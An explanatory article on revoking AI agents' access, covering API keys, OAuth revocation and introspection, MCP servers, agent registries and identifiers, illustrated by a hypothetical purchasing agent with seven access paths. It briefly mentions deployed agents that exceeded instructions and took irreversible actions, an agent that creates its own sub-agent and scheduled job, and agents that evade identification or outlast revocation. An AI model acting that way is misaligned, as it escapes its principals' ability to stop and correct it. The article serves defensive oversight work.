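# Revoking the permissions and credentials of AI agents

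## What an AI agent is granted and what it means to take it back

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending mail, querying a database or placing an order, and carries them out on other systems. Those systems require authorisation, so the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, must first give it access. The agent receives a credential, which is data that a system accepts as proof that its holder may act. Revocation takes the access back. In the strict sense, it is an issuer's recorded decision that systems should no longer accept a given credential or grant.

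Firms were withdrawing the passwords of departing staff and the keys of retired programs long before language models existed, and most of the mechanisms now used for AI agents come from that work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for digital identity, treats an agent that calls an outside service as one more client application. The agent fits this category imperfectly because a conventional program acts on button clicks and filled-in forms, while an agent has to work out what its principal wants from free text, images or a forwarded email thread. The principal can therefore seldom list in advance every permission the agent will need. South sees a conflict here with least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires.

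### How an agent comes to act on other systems

Every grant of access has three steps. A principal decides to allow something, an issuer turns the decision into a credential, and a resource server (the system that holds the data or the function) accepts the credential when the agent presents it. The resource server receives only the credential, so a change in the principal's decision has no effect until it reaches the server in some form. Most of the difficulty of revocation comes from this.

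The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed secret that gives a program access to a service, usually until someone deletes it. Anyone with a copy can use it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that copies of a key are cryptographically indistinguishable, so the service cannot tell an agent from a colleague's script using the same key. Such sharing seems common. In survey figures they cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Deleting a shared key cuts off the agent and everything else that uses it.

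OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let an app into her account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that it was designed to address a problem with sharing passwords. People used to give outside applications their password, and could then cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others. OAuth gives each application its own credential and separates four roles. In Hardt's example, a user (the resource owner) wants a printing service (the client) to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site (the resource server). She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts (the authorization server) and approves the request there. That server then issues the printing service an access token, and the printing service never learns her password. With an AI agent, the principal is usually the resource owner and the agent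 is the client.

An access token has a limited lifetime and a limited scope, such as permission to read mail but not send it. The client presents the token with each request. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client sends only to that server to get a new access token when the old one expires. Hardt's specification does not cover how the authorization server and the resource server communicate. The authorization server can therefore record a revocation while the resource server continues to accept the token, for a time that depends on how the resource server checks tokens.

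Many agents reach their tools through a further layer, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a search of the invoices. The application that the user runs contains an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server that offers the tools. MCP is clearly not a niche standard. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July revision, though downloads are only a loose measure of use.

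An MCP server can be a program on the user's own machine or a remote service (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and revocation differs considerably between the two. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional. A remote server that implements it acts as an OAuth resource server and requires a token with every request. A local server that communicates through standard input and output instead takes its credentials from its environment, typically a settings file, so there may be no OAuth token to revoke.

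The MCP server often connects to another system, such as a customer database, and logs in to it with a credential that the agent may never hold. South observed in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this login and that developers often built their own. Even a plain deployment thus involves more parties than a user and an application. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists a user, a host application and one or more clients, with servers behind them.

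### A purchasing agent with seven access paths

A hypothetical firm has an AI agent buy its office equipment and spare parts. The agent compares offers, writes to suppliers, checks budgets, places orders and pays for them. After some months it has seven access paths. An access path is any credential, connection or scheduled task through which an agent can still cause an effect.

1. An API key from a model provider. The agent's program uses it to call the language model that chooses the actions.
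2. An OAuth grant to the firm's mail, with access tokens that last 60 minutes and a refresh token to replace them.
3. A connection to a remote MCP server for the firm's accounts, where the agent reads budgets and enters invoices.
4. A local MCP server that opens the stock database with a password kept in a file.
5. A virtual card, that is, a payment card number without the plastic, with a monthly limit of 5,000 dollars.
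6. A sub-agent, which the purchasing agent started in order to collect quotes, and which holds a token of its own.
7. A nightly job that reorders parts when stock runs low. The agent scheduled it under a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

People at the firm set up the first five. The agent itself added the sub-agent and the nightly job by delegation, which means passing some or all of one's authority to another party. A purchasing manager who wants the agent stopped cannot revoke all seven in one step, because different parties control them. The model provider can disable its key and the card issuer can block the card, but only the firm's administrator can change the database password.

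### Revocation, expiry, cancellation, shutdown and undoing

People use "stopping the agent" for five different events, and each can happen without the other four.

Suppose the manager notices at 10:00 that the agent is emailing suppliers the firm has barred, and withdraws its permission to use email. Once the email provider records the withdrawal, the permission has been revoked, but nothing else has changed. The program is still running, its latest access token has forty minutes left before it expires, the task of finding a supplier is still open, and the emails already sent are in the suppliers' inboxes.

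An issuer can revoke a single access token, the grant behind it, or the agent's whole identity in the firm's systems. An agent that loses only an access token may fetch another. When a firm retires an agent or suspects it has been compromised, South says the firm should delete the agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system, because revoking the current credentials is not enough.

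An access token expires without anyone having to act. The token for the mail lapses after 60 minutes because the issuer set that lifetime when it created the token. Normally the agent then presents its refresh token and receives a new access token without anyone noticing. The agent can therefore keep its access to the mail beyond the hour, for as long as the authorization server accepts the refresh token.

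Cancellation applies to a single task and leaves the agent's access in place. If the manager cancels an order for forty chairs, the agent drops the order but keeps all seven access paths for whatever it does next. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that both MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, define cancellation as a request that relies on the other side's cooperation. An acknowledgement shows only that a task endpoint accepted the request or tried to act on it. Work that the task had already started elsewhere may continue.

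Shutdown stops a running program or the model behind it, but leaves the agent's credentials valid. If an administrator switches off the machine on which the purchasing agent runs, the nightly job still places its orders from another server, and the sub-agent's token still works. If the firm instead deletes the API key for the model, the program can no longer choose its next action, but the mail grant, the card and the other grants stay valid. The program would resume if someone connected it to another provider's model. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the authority that a principal has delegated. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, so the end of one process is poor evidence that the agent has stopped.

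Undoing reverses an effect. If the supplier takes back the forty chairs and refunds the money, the agent keeps every permission it had. Even a perfect revocation of all seven paths would not recover any of the money. Zhu and Wang separate the two in their proposed protocol for certifying that a withdrawn authority can cause no further effects. Whatever a system irreversibly accepted before the block took effect remains done.

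Even after several of these events have occurred, an action the agent started can still take effect. In a case that Zhu and Wang construct, an agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. A controller then receives a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's original token and watches the process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. The same thing could happen with the purchasing agent if its sub-agent had reserved twenty laptops that a supplier's system was due to confirm overnight.

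Zhu and Wang also tested the problem, without real outside providers. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the work and in one that only retired the authority at its source. The action was refused in two runs that also placed a barrier at the receiving system. Zhu and Wang designed these runs to exhibit the failure, so the results show that it can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

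### Why it matters for AI risk

Developers test agents before release, but tests cover only a sample of situations, and the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so some faults will appear only after deployment. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Correcting a fault may mean retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or replacing it, all of which take time, and the agent will keep acting until then unless someone can stop it.

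Revocation doesn't need the agent's cooperation, whereas cancellation relies on the agent's program to comply with a request to stop, and compliance is least certain when the agent is faulty. The resource server, which is outside the agent, refuses a revoked credential whatever the model outputs. However, this blocks only the credentials that somebody thought to revoke, and the purchasing agent has already created two access paths for itself.

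Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a legal version of the argument in *Law at the Speed of AI*, based on the law of negligence, under which liability depends on what harm a careful person would have foreseen and what precautions were available. Published incidents already include deployed agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. They argue that such harm is therefore foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular act, and conclude that a responsible director or public official could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow its revocation. This extends general principles to a new case, and Blycha and colleagues are not neutral, since they propose their own legal registration system with revocation built in. Still, once it is known that agents sometimes act this way, it takes little further reasoning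 to conclude that there must be a way to cut them off.

One can measure whether a deployer is able to revoke an agent's access. Cut-off time is the time from the order to revoke until the last action accepted under the revoked authority. Completeness is the share of the agent's known access paths that are closed to it when tested.

The speed of a revocation does not indicate how complete it is. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes an agent workflow whose authority is stored in the memory of eight tool gateways, the checkpoints between the agent and its tools. The issuer sends a signed revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, but four gateways keep the old authority and can still change files and database records. The other four might have refused the agent within a second, so timing only those would make the revocation look excellent. The purchasing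 manager could make the same mistake by blocking the card and the mail in two minutes and never learning about the nightly job.

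## Finding everything an agent holds: inventories, identifiers and activity logs

A firm can measure completeness only against the access paths it knows about. If the purchasing firm knows of three of its agent's seven paths and closes all three, it will calculate 100% completeness, but the true figure is 43% because four paths remain open. The firm therefore needs a full list of paths before anything goes wrong.

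*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) examines what firms need in order to explain their agents' behaviour. Almost all the practitioners who took part wanted to start with an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One of them said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

### Compiling the list and checking it against the logs

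An agent registry is an up-to-date inventory of a firm's agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes rules for governing machine identities. Under these rules, each registry entry records the agent's owner, its business purpose, its access, the date it received that access, the systems involved and the date of the next review. The firm must register an agent before deploying it, and update the entry when the agent's access or owner changes or when the agent is retired.

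Those fields are enough to find the person responsible, but whoever has to cut the agent off needs more detail. A firm can collect it in five steps:

1. List the agents and name a person as the owner of each.
2. List each agent's credentials (keys, tokens, passwords, cards), where copies of them are, and who can cancel them.
3. List its connections to tools. For every MCP server, add the credential with which that server logs in to the next system.
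4. List what the agent has set going itself, such as sub-agents and scheduled tasks.
5. Compare the result with the logs of the systems that accept these credentials, and investigate any activity that matches nothing on the list.

Software can do much of the comparison. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that runs at set intervals and collects traces, the records that AI applications emit as they work. It looks up each trace's source in the registry. If the source has no entry, the program creates one marked "pending review", flags it as needing an owner and a risk class, and assigns the administrator to complete the registration. It also records every scan, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can see when the last scan ran.

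Such a program finds only applications that send traces to the systems it reads. An agent that an employee installed on her own laptop may send none. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) deals with these unapproved agents. It reviews more than a decade of research on shadow IT (software that staff use without their employer's approval) and finds that firms underestimate how much of it they have. Some security products that run on staff computers have recently begun to report named local agents.

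The list can include access that the agent has never used, but it omits anything nobody wrote down. The logs can reveal some of that unrecorded access, if the agent used it during the period they cover. If the purchasing agent had saved a spare database password that it never used and nobody wrote down, neither the list nor the logs would show it, and the firm would have to search its files for stored credentials.

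Many firms would begin with their identity console, the administrator's screen for the accounts and applications that use the firm's central login. Suppose the mail and accounts systems use this login, but the stock database, the card and the language model do not. The console would then show two of the purchasing agent's seven paths, plus a service account that nobody could link to the agent.

| Access path | What the identity console shows | Where else to look |
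|---|---|---|
| API key for the model | Nothing | The model provider's account page and invoices |
| OAuth grant to the mail | An application with access to a mailbox | The mail provider's list of connected applications |
| Remote MCP server for the accounts | The connection, but not the server's own login to the accounts system | The MCP server's settings |
| Local MCP server for the stock database | Nothing | Files on the agent's machine and the database's login records |
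| Virtual card | Nothing | The card issuer's website and statements |
| Sub-agent | Nothing, or activity that looks like the purchasing agent's | The purchasing agent's activity log |
| Nightly job | A service account with no link to the agent | The scheduler on the server that runs the job |

Sub-agents are probably the hardest to find. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observed that there were no methods for determining when an agent has created another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an OAuth token belongs to a single service and does not link a sub-agent to its creator, so a sub-agent's token is of limited help.

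### Why shared keys and impersonation prevent selective revocation

Selective revocation cuts off one agent and leaves everyone else's access alone, which is impossible while the purchasing agent shares a key with a colleague's stock report. Blocking the agent's network address instead is unreliable, since addresses can change and several users can share one. The firm could give the colleague a new key before deleting the old one, but it would first have to find out who uses the old key, and it cannot do that from a log that records only the shared key.

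Impersonation causes the same trouble with human accounts. An agent impersonates its user when it uses her password or her open browser session. According to South, services then often log the agent's calls exactly like hers. The purchasing manager could stop such an agent at the service only by locking her own account, and nobody could tell from the service's log which orders were hers. Browser agents are especially difficult because they click through the same pages as a person and bypass the controls on interfaces meant for programs.

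South recommends that an agent act on a user's behalf under its own name. The access token then identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. The mail server can refuse every token that identifies this agent and still serve the manager. The firm can also give each agent its own permissions and expiry date, and see in the log which agent did what.

When an agent works for several people, an inventory has to record its identifier, its permissions and whose authority each permission rests on. If two managers have each authorised the same quote-collecting agent, it should keep working for one when the other withdraws. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called VERA that stores delegations as a graph and maintains a shared agent's access while at least one independent path of authorisation remains. South reported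 in 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared in this way.

### Proposals for agent identifiers

The idea of an identifier that stays with an agent across services was developed largely by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, with various co-authors.

*Visibility into AI Agents* sketched a system of agent identifiers in January 2024. The deployer, meaning whoever runs the agent, would attach an identifier to the agent's requests. An "agent card" would list the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and say whether a user or another agent started it. A regulator who hears of a scam could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down.

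Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier with one part for the AI system and one for the instance, which is roughly a single chat session. They suggest adding a description of the system, a link to past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer issues the ID and sends it with each request, and the service that receives it checks the deployer's digital signature. This check exposes a forged ID, but an attacker could still copy a genuine one onto their own agent, so the deployer must also tie the ID to the particular output.

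Withdrawing an agent's access depends on several parties acting separately. Chan and colleagues give the example of a recommendation agent that malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums. Each forum can revoke its own API token, but the agent can still turn to new services, and the forums cannot tell from the tokens that they are dealing with the same agent. If the agent has an ID, each service can block and report it, and the deployer can shut it down after receiving several complaints about the same ID. The scheme fails if the deployer does not respond. A user can also manually copy the old conversation into a new instance, which has a new ID and no link to the old instance.

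*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds a link to a person or company that can answer for the agent. It also adds certificates, which are verifiable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can reach. Users, deployers or outside auditors could make these claims, and anyone dealing with the agent could check them. An agent whose certificate is revoked can keep running, but it loses the trust of those who check.

 

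*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for granting authority to agents. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind "log in with your existing account" buttons, and uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token, which the user signs, sets out what this user allows this agent to do. A service that receives the delegation token can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action.

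The delegation ends when its token expires or when the user withdraws it through a revocation endpoint, an online address that handles such requests. Neither the user nor the agent needs a new identity afterwards. South and colleagues also propose giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so an employee who changes jobs could lose the work credential and keep the other.

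### Revoking a credential and de-provisioning an agent

South uses "de-provisioning" to mean deleting an agent's identity and all the entitlements attached to it. An agent that has lost only its credentials may still be registered and be recognized by other systems, so it remains a dormant threat.

One white paper builds on SCIM, a standard that firms use to create and remove staff accounts across many applications as people join and leave. A draft extension to SCIM adds a record type for agents, which lists each agent's attributes, owners and group memberships. The firm's identity provider, the system behind its central login, holds the record and passes it to the connected applications. To retire an agent, the firm deletes the record and sends a signal to those applications, which remove the agent from their access lists. Someone must also transfer or close whatever the agent owned. On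 consumer platforms, the user starts the process, for example by deleting a custom agent.

For the purchasing agent, this would end access to the mail and the accounts. It would also disable the nightly job's service account if the firm had recorded that account as the agent's. The card issuer, the model provider and the stock database have no link to the firm's identity provider, so the signal would not reach them, and the owner would have to work through the inventory by hand. After deleting the identity, the firm should keep the registry entry, marked as retired, so that people can still look up the agent named in old log entries.

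Standards for managing agent identities were unfinished in spring 2026. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reviews four Internet-Drafts on the subject from early that year. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and they expire after six months unless renewed. One draft covers creating and removing agents through SCIM. Another puts the identities of the agent and its owner into one credential, and a third adds fields for agents to a common token format. The fourth, AIMS, combines existing standards into a general model, but its authorization section was still a placeholder.

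Among the options they reviewed in April, Otsuka and colleagues rated only SPIFFE and related IETF work as ready for production. SPIFFE identifies running programs. An authority inside the firm's infrastructure inspects a program and issues it a short-lived certificate, which other services there check. The program loses its identity soon after the authority stops renewing the certificate. SPIFFE does not specify what the program may do, and South notes that it depends on control of the infrastructure, so it does not readily extend to another company's systems.

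The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation, and a separate NIST initiative on agent standards had begun in February. Neither provided an identifier that a firm could issue, check or withdraw.

Prakash proposes a protocol in which a firm publishes a signed document on its web domain with the agent's public keys and their expiry dates. The key in his sample document is valid for three months, which is far too long to wait if an agent misbehaves. The firm would need to remove the key early, and other systems would need to fetch the document again. In Prakash's own test on a working MCP deployment, checking identities with the protocol added only 0.22 milliseconds.

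### What a log entry must record

An activity log helps with revocation only if a reader can trace an unwanted action to the credential that allowed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the permission the agent used, the time or session, and evidence of what led to the call. The chain runs from the human user through the organisation that operates the agent to the agent and any sub-agents.

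Revocation requires two more fields. The firm needs an identifier for the credential (never the secret itself) to know which issuer to contact. It also needs a note of whether the server accepted or refused the request, so that it can calculate the cut-off time. Suppose the purchasing firm's log shows only that a service account ordered 200 filters at 02:10. The manager can cancel the order, but she will not learn that her agent scheduled the job or that it will order again the next night.

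Both the deployer and the services can keep logs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues explain that a deployer sees all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a service sees only the requests it receives. The deployer's log is therefore better for finding sub-agents and unknown connections. The service's log is better evidence that access has ended, because the service decides whether to accept each request.

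Logs also have to be kept long enough. Chan and colleagues suggest sometimes keeping them well beyond an agent's lifetime, since its effects may appear late and a user may start a successor with the same inputs and memory. They mention a Google service that kept logs for 72 hours under its "no-logging" terms. A 72-hour log would record the nightly job three times but could easily miss a monthly card payment. Some firms are also legally required to keep records for longer.

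### How many organisations know their agents

The available figures suggest that most organisations could not produce such an inventory, though the evidence is weak. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% use shared API keys for them, and the rest, about a third, let agents use credentials that belong to people. They do not say who answered the survey behind these figures, who paid for it or how it worded the question. The wording matters because a firm may register every agent separately and still let several of them share a key.

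*Who Governs the Machine?* states that most organisations lack a complete inventory of their agents' identities and a clear owner for them, though it too relies on another publication for this. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in firms, which found 144 for every human identity. Many of these presumably belong to ordinary programs, so an administrator has to pick out the ones that belong to agents.

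A 2025 scan by Knostic, a security company, found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers, according to Prakash. A server without authentication has no credential to revoke and cannot reliably record who called it. Servers that outsiders can scan may be less secure than those inside company networks, so the result may not apply to all MCP servers.

None of these figures measures how many organisations have a procedure for retiring an agent, but the survey allows a rough guess. A firm whose agents share credentials with people or other programs cannot retire one agent cleanly, so if the 21.9% figure is accurate, the share with a working procedure is probably no higher.

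### Objections to identifying agents

An identifier that tracks an agent across services also lets others track its user. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking people across websites with cookies, and warn that attackers or governments could obtain the database linking IDs to user accounts. In this and other papers, they and their co-authors suggest collecting less information where the risk is low, and having a trusted intermediary hold users' names and release them only to someone with good reason to ask.

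A pseudonymous identifier shared across services hides names better than it prevents tracking. Several services can block the same agent only if they can recognise it, which also lets them compare what it did. This conflict between revocation and privacy is much milder inside a firm, which is entitled to know what its purchasing agent buys. It is serious for personal assistants that handle information about someone's health or politics. For these assistants, a separate identifier for each service may be preferable, even though it makes revocation slower.

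A second worry concerns whoever issues the identifiers. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, users may have to choose among a few large companies and accept whatever those companies log or charge. Certifiers can also do their job badly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

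Chan and colleagues answer with the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites. A similar body could give identifiers to people who run their own agents. This seems a good answer for identifiers but a weaker one for certificates of good behaviour. Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address, which a machine can do, but nobody yet has a reliable test of how an agent will behave.

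The most dangerous agents may carry no identifier, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A malicious user can run an agent on their own hardware, steal or borrow an ID, or have the agent use websites as a person would. Services could limit how fast unidentified visitors may act and require an ID for large payments. South also describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its web requests, but an agent that wants to pass for a human can leave out the signature.

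These measures therefore help mainly with agents whose owners want to be able to stop them. The purchasing firm can make its own mail, accounts and stock systems refuse any request that lacks a separate identity. It can't impose that rule on a supplier's web shop, where the agent could still place an order as an ordinary customer.

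## Revoking API keys and OAuth tokens

The purchasing agent's credential inventory starts with an API key for the language model and an OAuth grant for the firm's mail. Revoking either one means changing a record at the issuer. The agent keeps its access until the system that receives its requests next checks that record, and some systems never check it.

### Deleting an API key

An API key is usually a long random string. When a program sends the key with a request, the service looks it up in its store of keys, finds the account it belongs to and decides whether to accept the request. Once someone deletes the key from the store, the lookup finds nothing and the service rejects the request.

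A large service keeps copies of its key store on many machines, and a deletion takes time to reach them all. Until the deletion reaches a machine, that machine still accepts the key. The delay matters most when a key has permission to create other keys, because its holder could create a second key before the first stops working, and deleting the first would not remove the second.

If other programs share the key, the firm should normally give them new keys before deleting it, but if the agent is doing damage, the firm should delete the key at once and repair the other programs afterwards. Either way, it should then check that the service refuses a harmless request made with the old key. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* also recommends searching the logs for anything the key's holder created while the key was exposed, such as new keys,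 accounts or role assignments.

Removing the key from a program's code does not revoke it, because the service still accepts it. The key also stays in the code's history if developers use Git, as they usually do, which stores every earlier version. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and directed an AI agent to it. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It recovered a cloud key that remained only in an old version.

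Leaked keys can stay valid for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that developers had published by mistake and that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The figure is weak evidence about keys in general, because it covers only leaked credentials and GitGuardian profits from concern about them. It does suggest that many owners never revoke a key even after it becomes public. Some of these owners probably knew about the leak, since GitGuardian says it has sent nearly 12 million warning emails to about six million developers.

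A forgotten key is more dangerous if it grants broad access. In a post on agent identity, NIST calls API keys and static bearer tokens (which work for anyone who holds them) "notorious for granting overly broad access". If the service allows it, the firm can limit the damage from a forgotten key by giving keys an expiry date and narrow permissions.

### What the OAuth revocation standard requires

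*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke an OAuth token. The client sends the token and its own credentials to the authorization server's revocation endpoint. The server checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this client. It then invalidates the token and replies with HTTP status code 200, which normally means success.

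Under the standard, an authorization server must support revoking refresh tokens but only "should" support revoking access tokens, which means it may leave this out if it has a good reason. The requirements differ because refresh tokens go back to the authorization server, which can refuse them on its own. Access tokens go to a resource server, which may belong to another company and may accept them without checking with the authorization server.

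If a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports access token revocation should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. A server that revokes an access token may also revoke the refresh token, but it doesn't have to. Revoking only the purchasing agent's access token may therefore achieve very little. It is safer to revoke the refresh token first, or the whole grant if the provider allows it.

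A 200 reply can also mislead, because the server sends the same code when the submitted token was already invalid. It does so because the client's goal of invalidating that token has already been met. An administrator who copies the token wrongly would therefore also get a 200 reply, while the real token kept working. A 503 reply means that the service is unavailable, so the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

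Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an ordinary application that gives up its own tokens when the user logs out or uninstalls it. They say the standard is not generally meant to defend against theft or abuse. The procedure is poorly suited to a misbehaving agent because the agent's own program has to make the request. The purchasing manager would instead open the mail provider's list of connected applications and remove the agent there. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that resource owners may revoke grants independently of the revocation endpoint, but they leave each provider to decide how to offer this.

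### How a revocation reaches the resource server

Suppose again that the manager withdraws the agent's mail permission at 10:00, when its access token has forty minutes left, and that the authorization server immediately invalidates the refresh token. The agent can't get another access token, but it may still be able to send mail with the one it has, depending on how the mail server checks tokens.

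A server that receives a token can check with the issuer whether it is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardised this check. For example, when an agent sends its access token to a mail server, the mail server forwards the token to the authorization server that issued it. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether it is valid at this mail server, then returns "active" or "inactive". An "active" response can include details such as the token's scope, its expiry time and the client it belongs to. For an inactive token, the authorization server should give no reason, to avoid disclosing its internal state to outsiders.

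If the mail server checks the token with the authorization server on every call, it rejects the agent's first request after that server processes the revocation. There can still be a short delay, because a large authorization server runs on many machines and some may receive the revocation later than others.

To save time and traffic, the mail server may store an answer and reuse it. If it stored "active" at 9:58 and keeps answers for five minutes, the agent can go on sending mail until 10:03, even if its token is revoked before then. Richer leaves the length of this window to the designers, who should weigh how sensitive the data are and how likely a revocation is. The server must not keep an answer past the token's stated expiry, and designers of a highly sensitive system can choose not to store answers.

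The other common design uses a self-contained token. The authorization server writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it with a private key. The mail server uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the contents are unaltered. It then accepts the request if the token has not expired and its permissions allow the request, without contacting the authorization server.

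Revoking a token doesn't change the token itself. Its signature is still genuine and its expiry time is still 10:40, so the mail server accepts the agent's requests until then. An agent that sends one email every ten seconds would send 240 in those forty minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose signed tokens for groups of AI agents in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. They concede that revoking a token is "extremely hard or even impossible" if its receiver checks it entirely offline.

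As a drastic remedy, the issuer can withdraw the key it uses to sign tokens. Every resource server that drops the matching public key will then refuse all tokens signed with the withdrawn key. This also cuts off every other user and program whose tokens were signed with that key. The revocation may still be incomplete, since Wes (2026), a pseudonymous security writer, warns in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that an application may go on trusting an old signing certificate in its local cache.

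Some systems tie a token to a private key that only the rightful client holds, so a copied token is useless on its own. NIST says one such method, DPoP, can prevent many kinds of token theft. But DPoP does not speed up revoking the agent's own access, because the agent holds both the token and the key.

### Short lifetimes, lookups and pushed events

A system designer can shorten the delay by giving tokens short lifetimes, having the resource server look tokens up, or having the issuer send a message when it revokes something.

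A short access token lifetime is the simplest to add because it needs no new connection between the two servers. However, it gives no protection while the refresh token still works. After someone revokes the refresh token, an access token with a five-minute lifetime works for at most five more minutes.

The table compares the drawbacks for a hypothetical agent that makes ten calls a minute, around the clock, to a single resource server. It assumes that somebody has revoked the refresh token, that the authorization server processes the revocation immediately, and that the resource server refuses any token it needs to look up but cannot.

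| Method | Longest cut-off time | Requests to the authorization server per day | Effect of a 30-minute outage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tokens lasting 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 24 renewals | About half of such agents lose access at some point |
| Signed tokens lasting 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 renewals | All lose access within 5 minutes |
| Lookup on every call | Close to zero | 14,400 lookups | All lose access at once |
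| Lookup with answers kept for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 lookups | All lose access within 5 minutes |
| Signed tokens lasting 60 minutes, plus pushed events | Delivery time, or 60 minutes if the event fails to arrive | 24 renewals | About half lose access at some point, and new revocations may not get through |

Five-minute tokens and five-minute caching give the same result in this example, but they differ once the agent uses several services. With caching, each service makes its own lookups, which adds to the load, but each can also choose how long to keep the answers. A payment service could check the token on every request, while a parts catalogue keeps its answers for an hour. A token's lifetime, however, is the same at every service.

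The outage column depends on whether a resource server accepts or refuses tokens when it cannot reach the authorization server. Accepting them keeps honest agents working but also restores access to an agent whose token somebody revoked a minute earlier. Anyone able to overload the authorization server could then undo revocations. Lodderstedt and colleagues warned that malicious clients might flood the revocation endpoint with requests. Accepting this risk may be reasonable when an agent is reading a catalogue, but the server should refuse the token when the agent is placing an order.

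Subramanian and Sengupta think that being able to revoke access usually justifies the extra network step. That seems right for AI agents in particular. A language model often takes a second or more to choose its next action, so a lookup that takes a few hundredths of a second barely slows it down. The extra step matters more for a service that handles millions of requests from ordinary programs, since it would have to make a lookup for those too unless it could distinguish them from agents' requests.

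Pushing revocation events to resource servers is meant to allow fast revocation even when tokens are long-lived. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote in 2013, there was no standard way for an authorization server to tell resource servers about a revocation. The OpenID Foundation has since published two specifications that help. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another over a standing connection called a stream. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, including "session revoked".

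An administrator could disable the purchasing agent in the firm's identity provider at 10:00. The identity provider would then send a "session revoked" event to the mail provider, which would match the identifier in the event to the agent's session and mark it as ended. The mail server would refuse the agent's next request, even though the token's signature is genuine and the token has not expired.

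Each of these steps can fail without the agent or the administrator noticing. The mail provider may not subscribe to the stream, may use a different identifier for the agent, or may record the event without passing it to the servers that check tokens. Designers who rely on events should therefore keep token lifetimes moderate, so that if an event is lost, the agent keeps its access for an hour rather than a day.

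As a compromise between looking up and pushing, the issuer can publish a compressed list with the status of many tokens, which resource servers download at intervals. The IETF draft Token Status List defines such a list. One download covers many agents, and the delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how often a server fetches the list.

### Revoking all of a user's tokens from outside

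The revocation endpoint in RFC 7009 serves the client that holds the token. In the Internet-Draft *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) of the identity company Okta proposes an endpoint for other parties, such as a firm's identity provider or a security tool. They send the authorization server a request that names a user. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require her to log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate her access tokens, but the draft does not require this because it may be technically infeasible with self-contained tokens.

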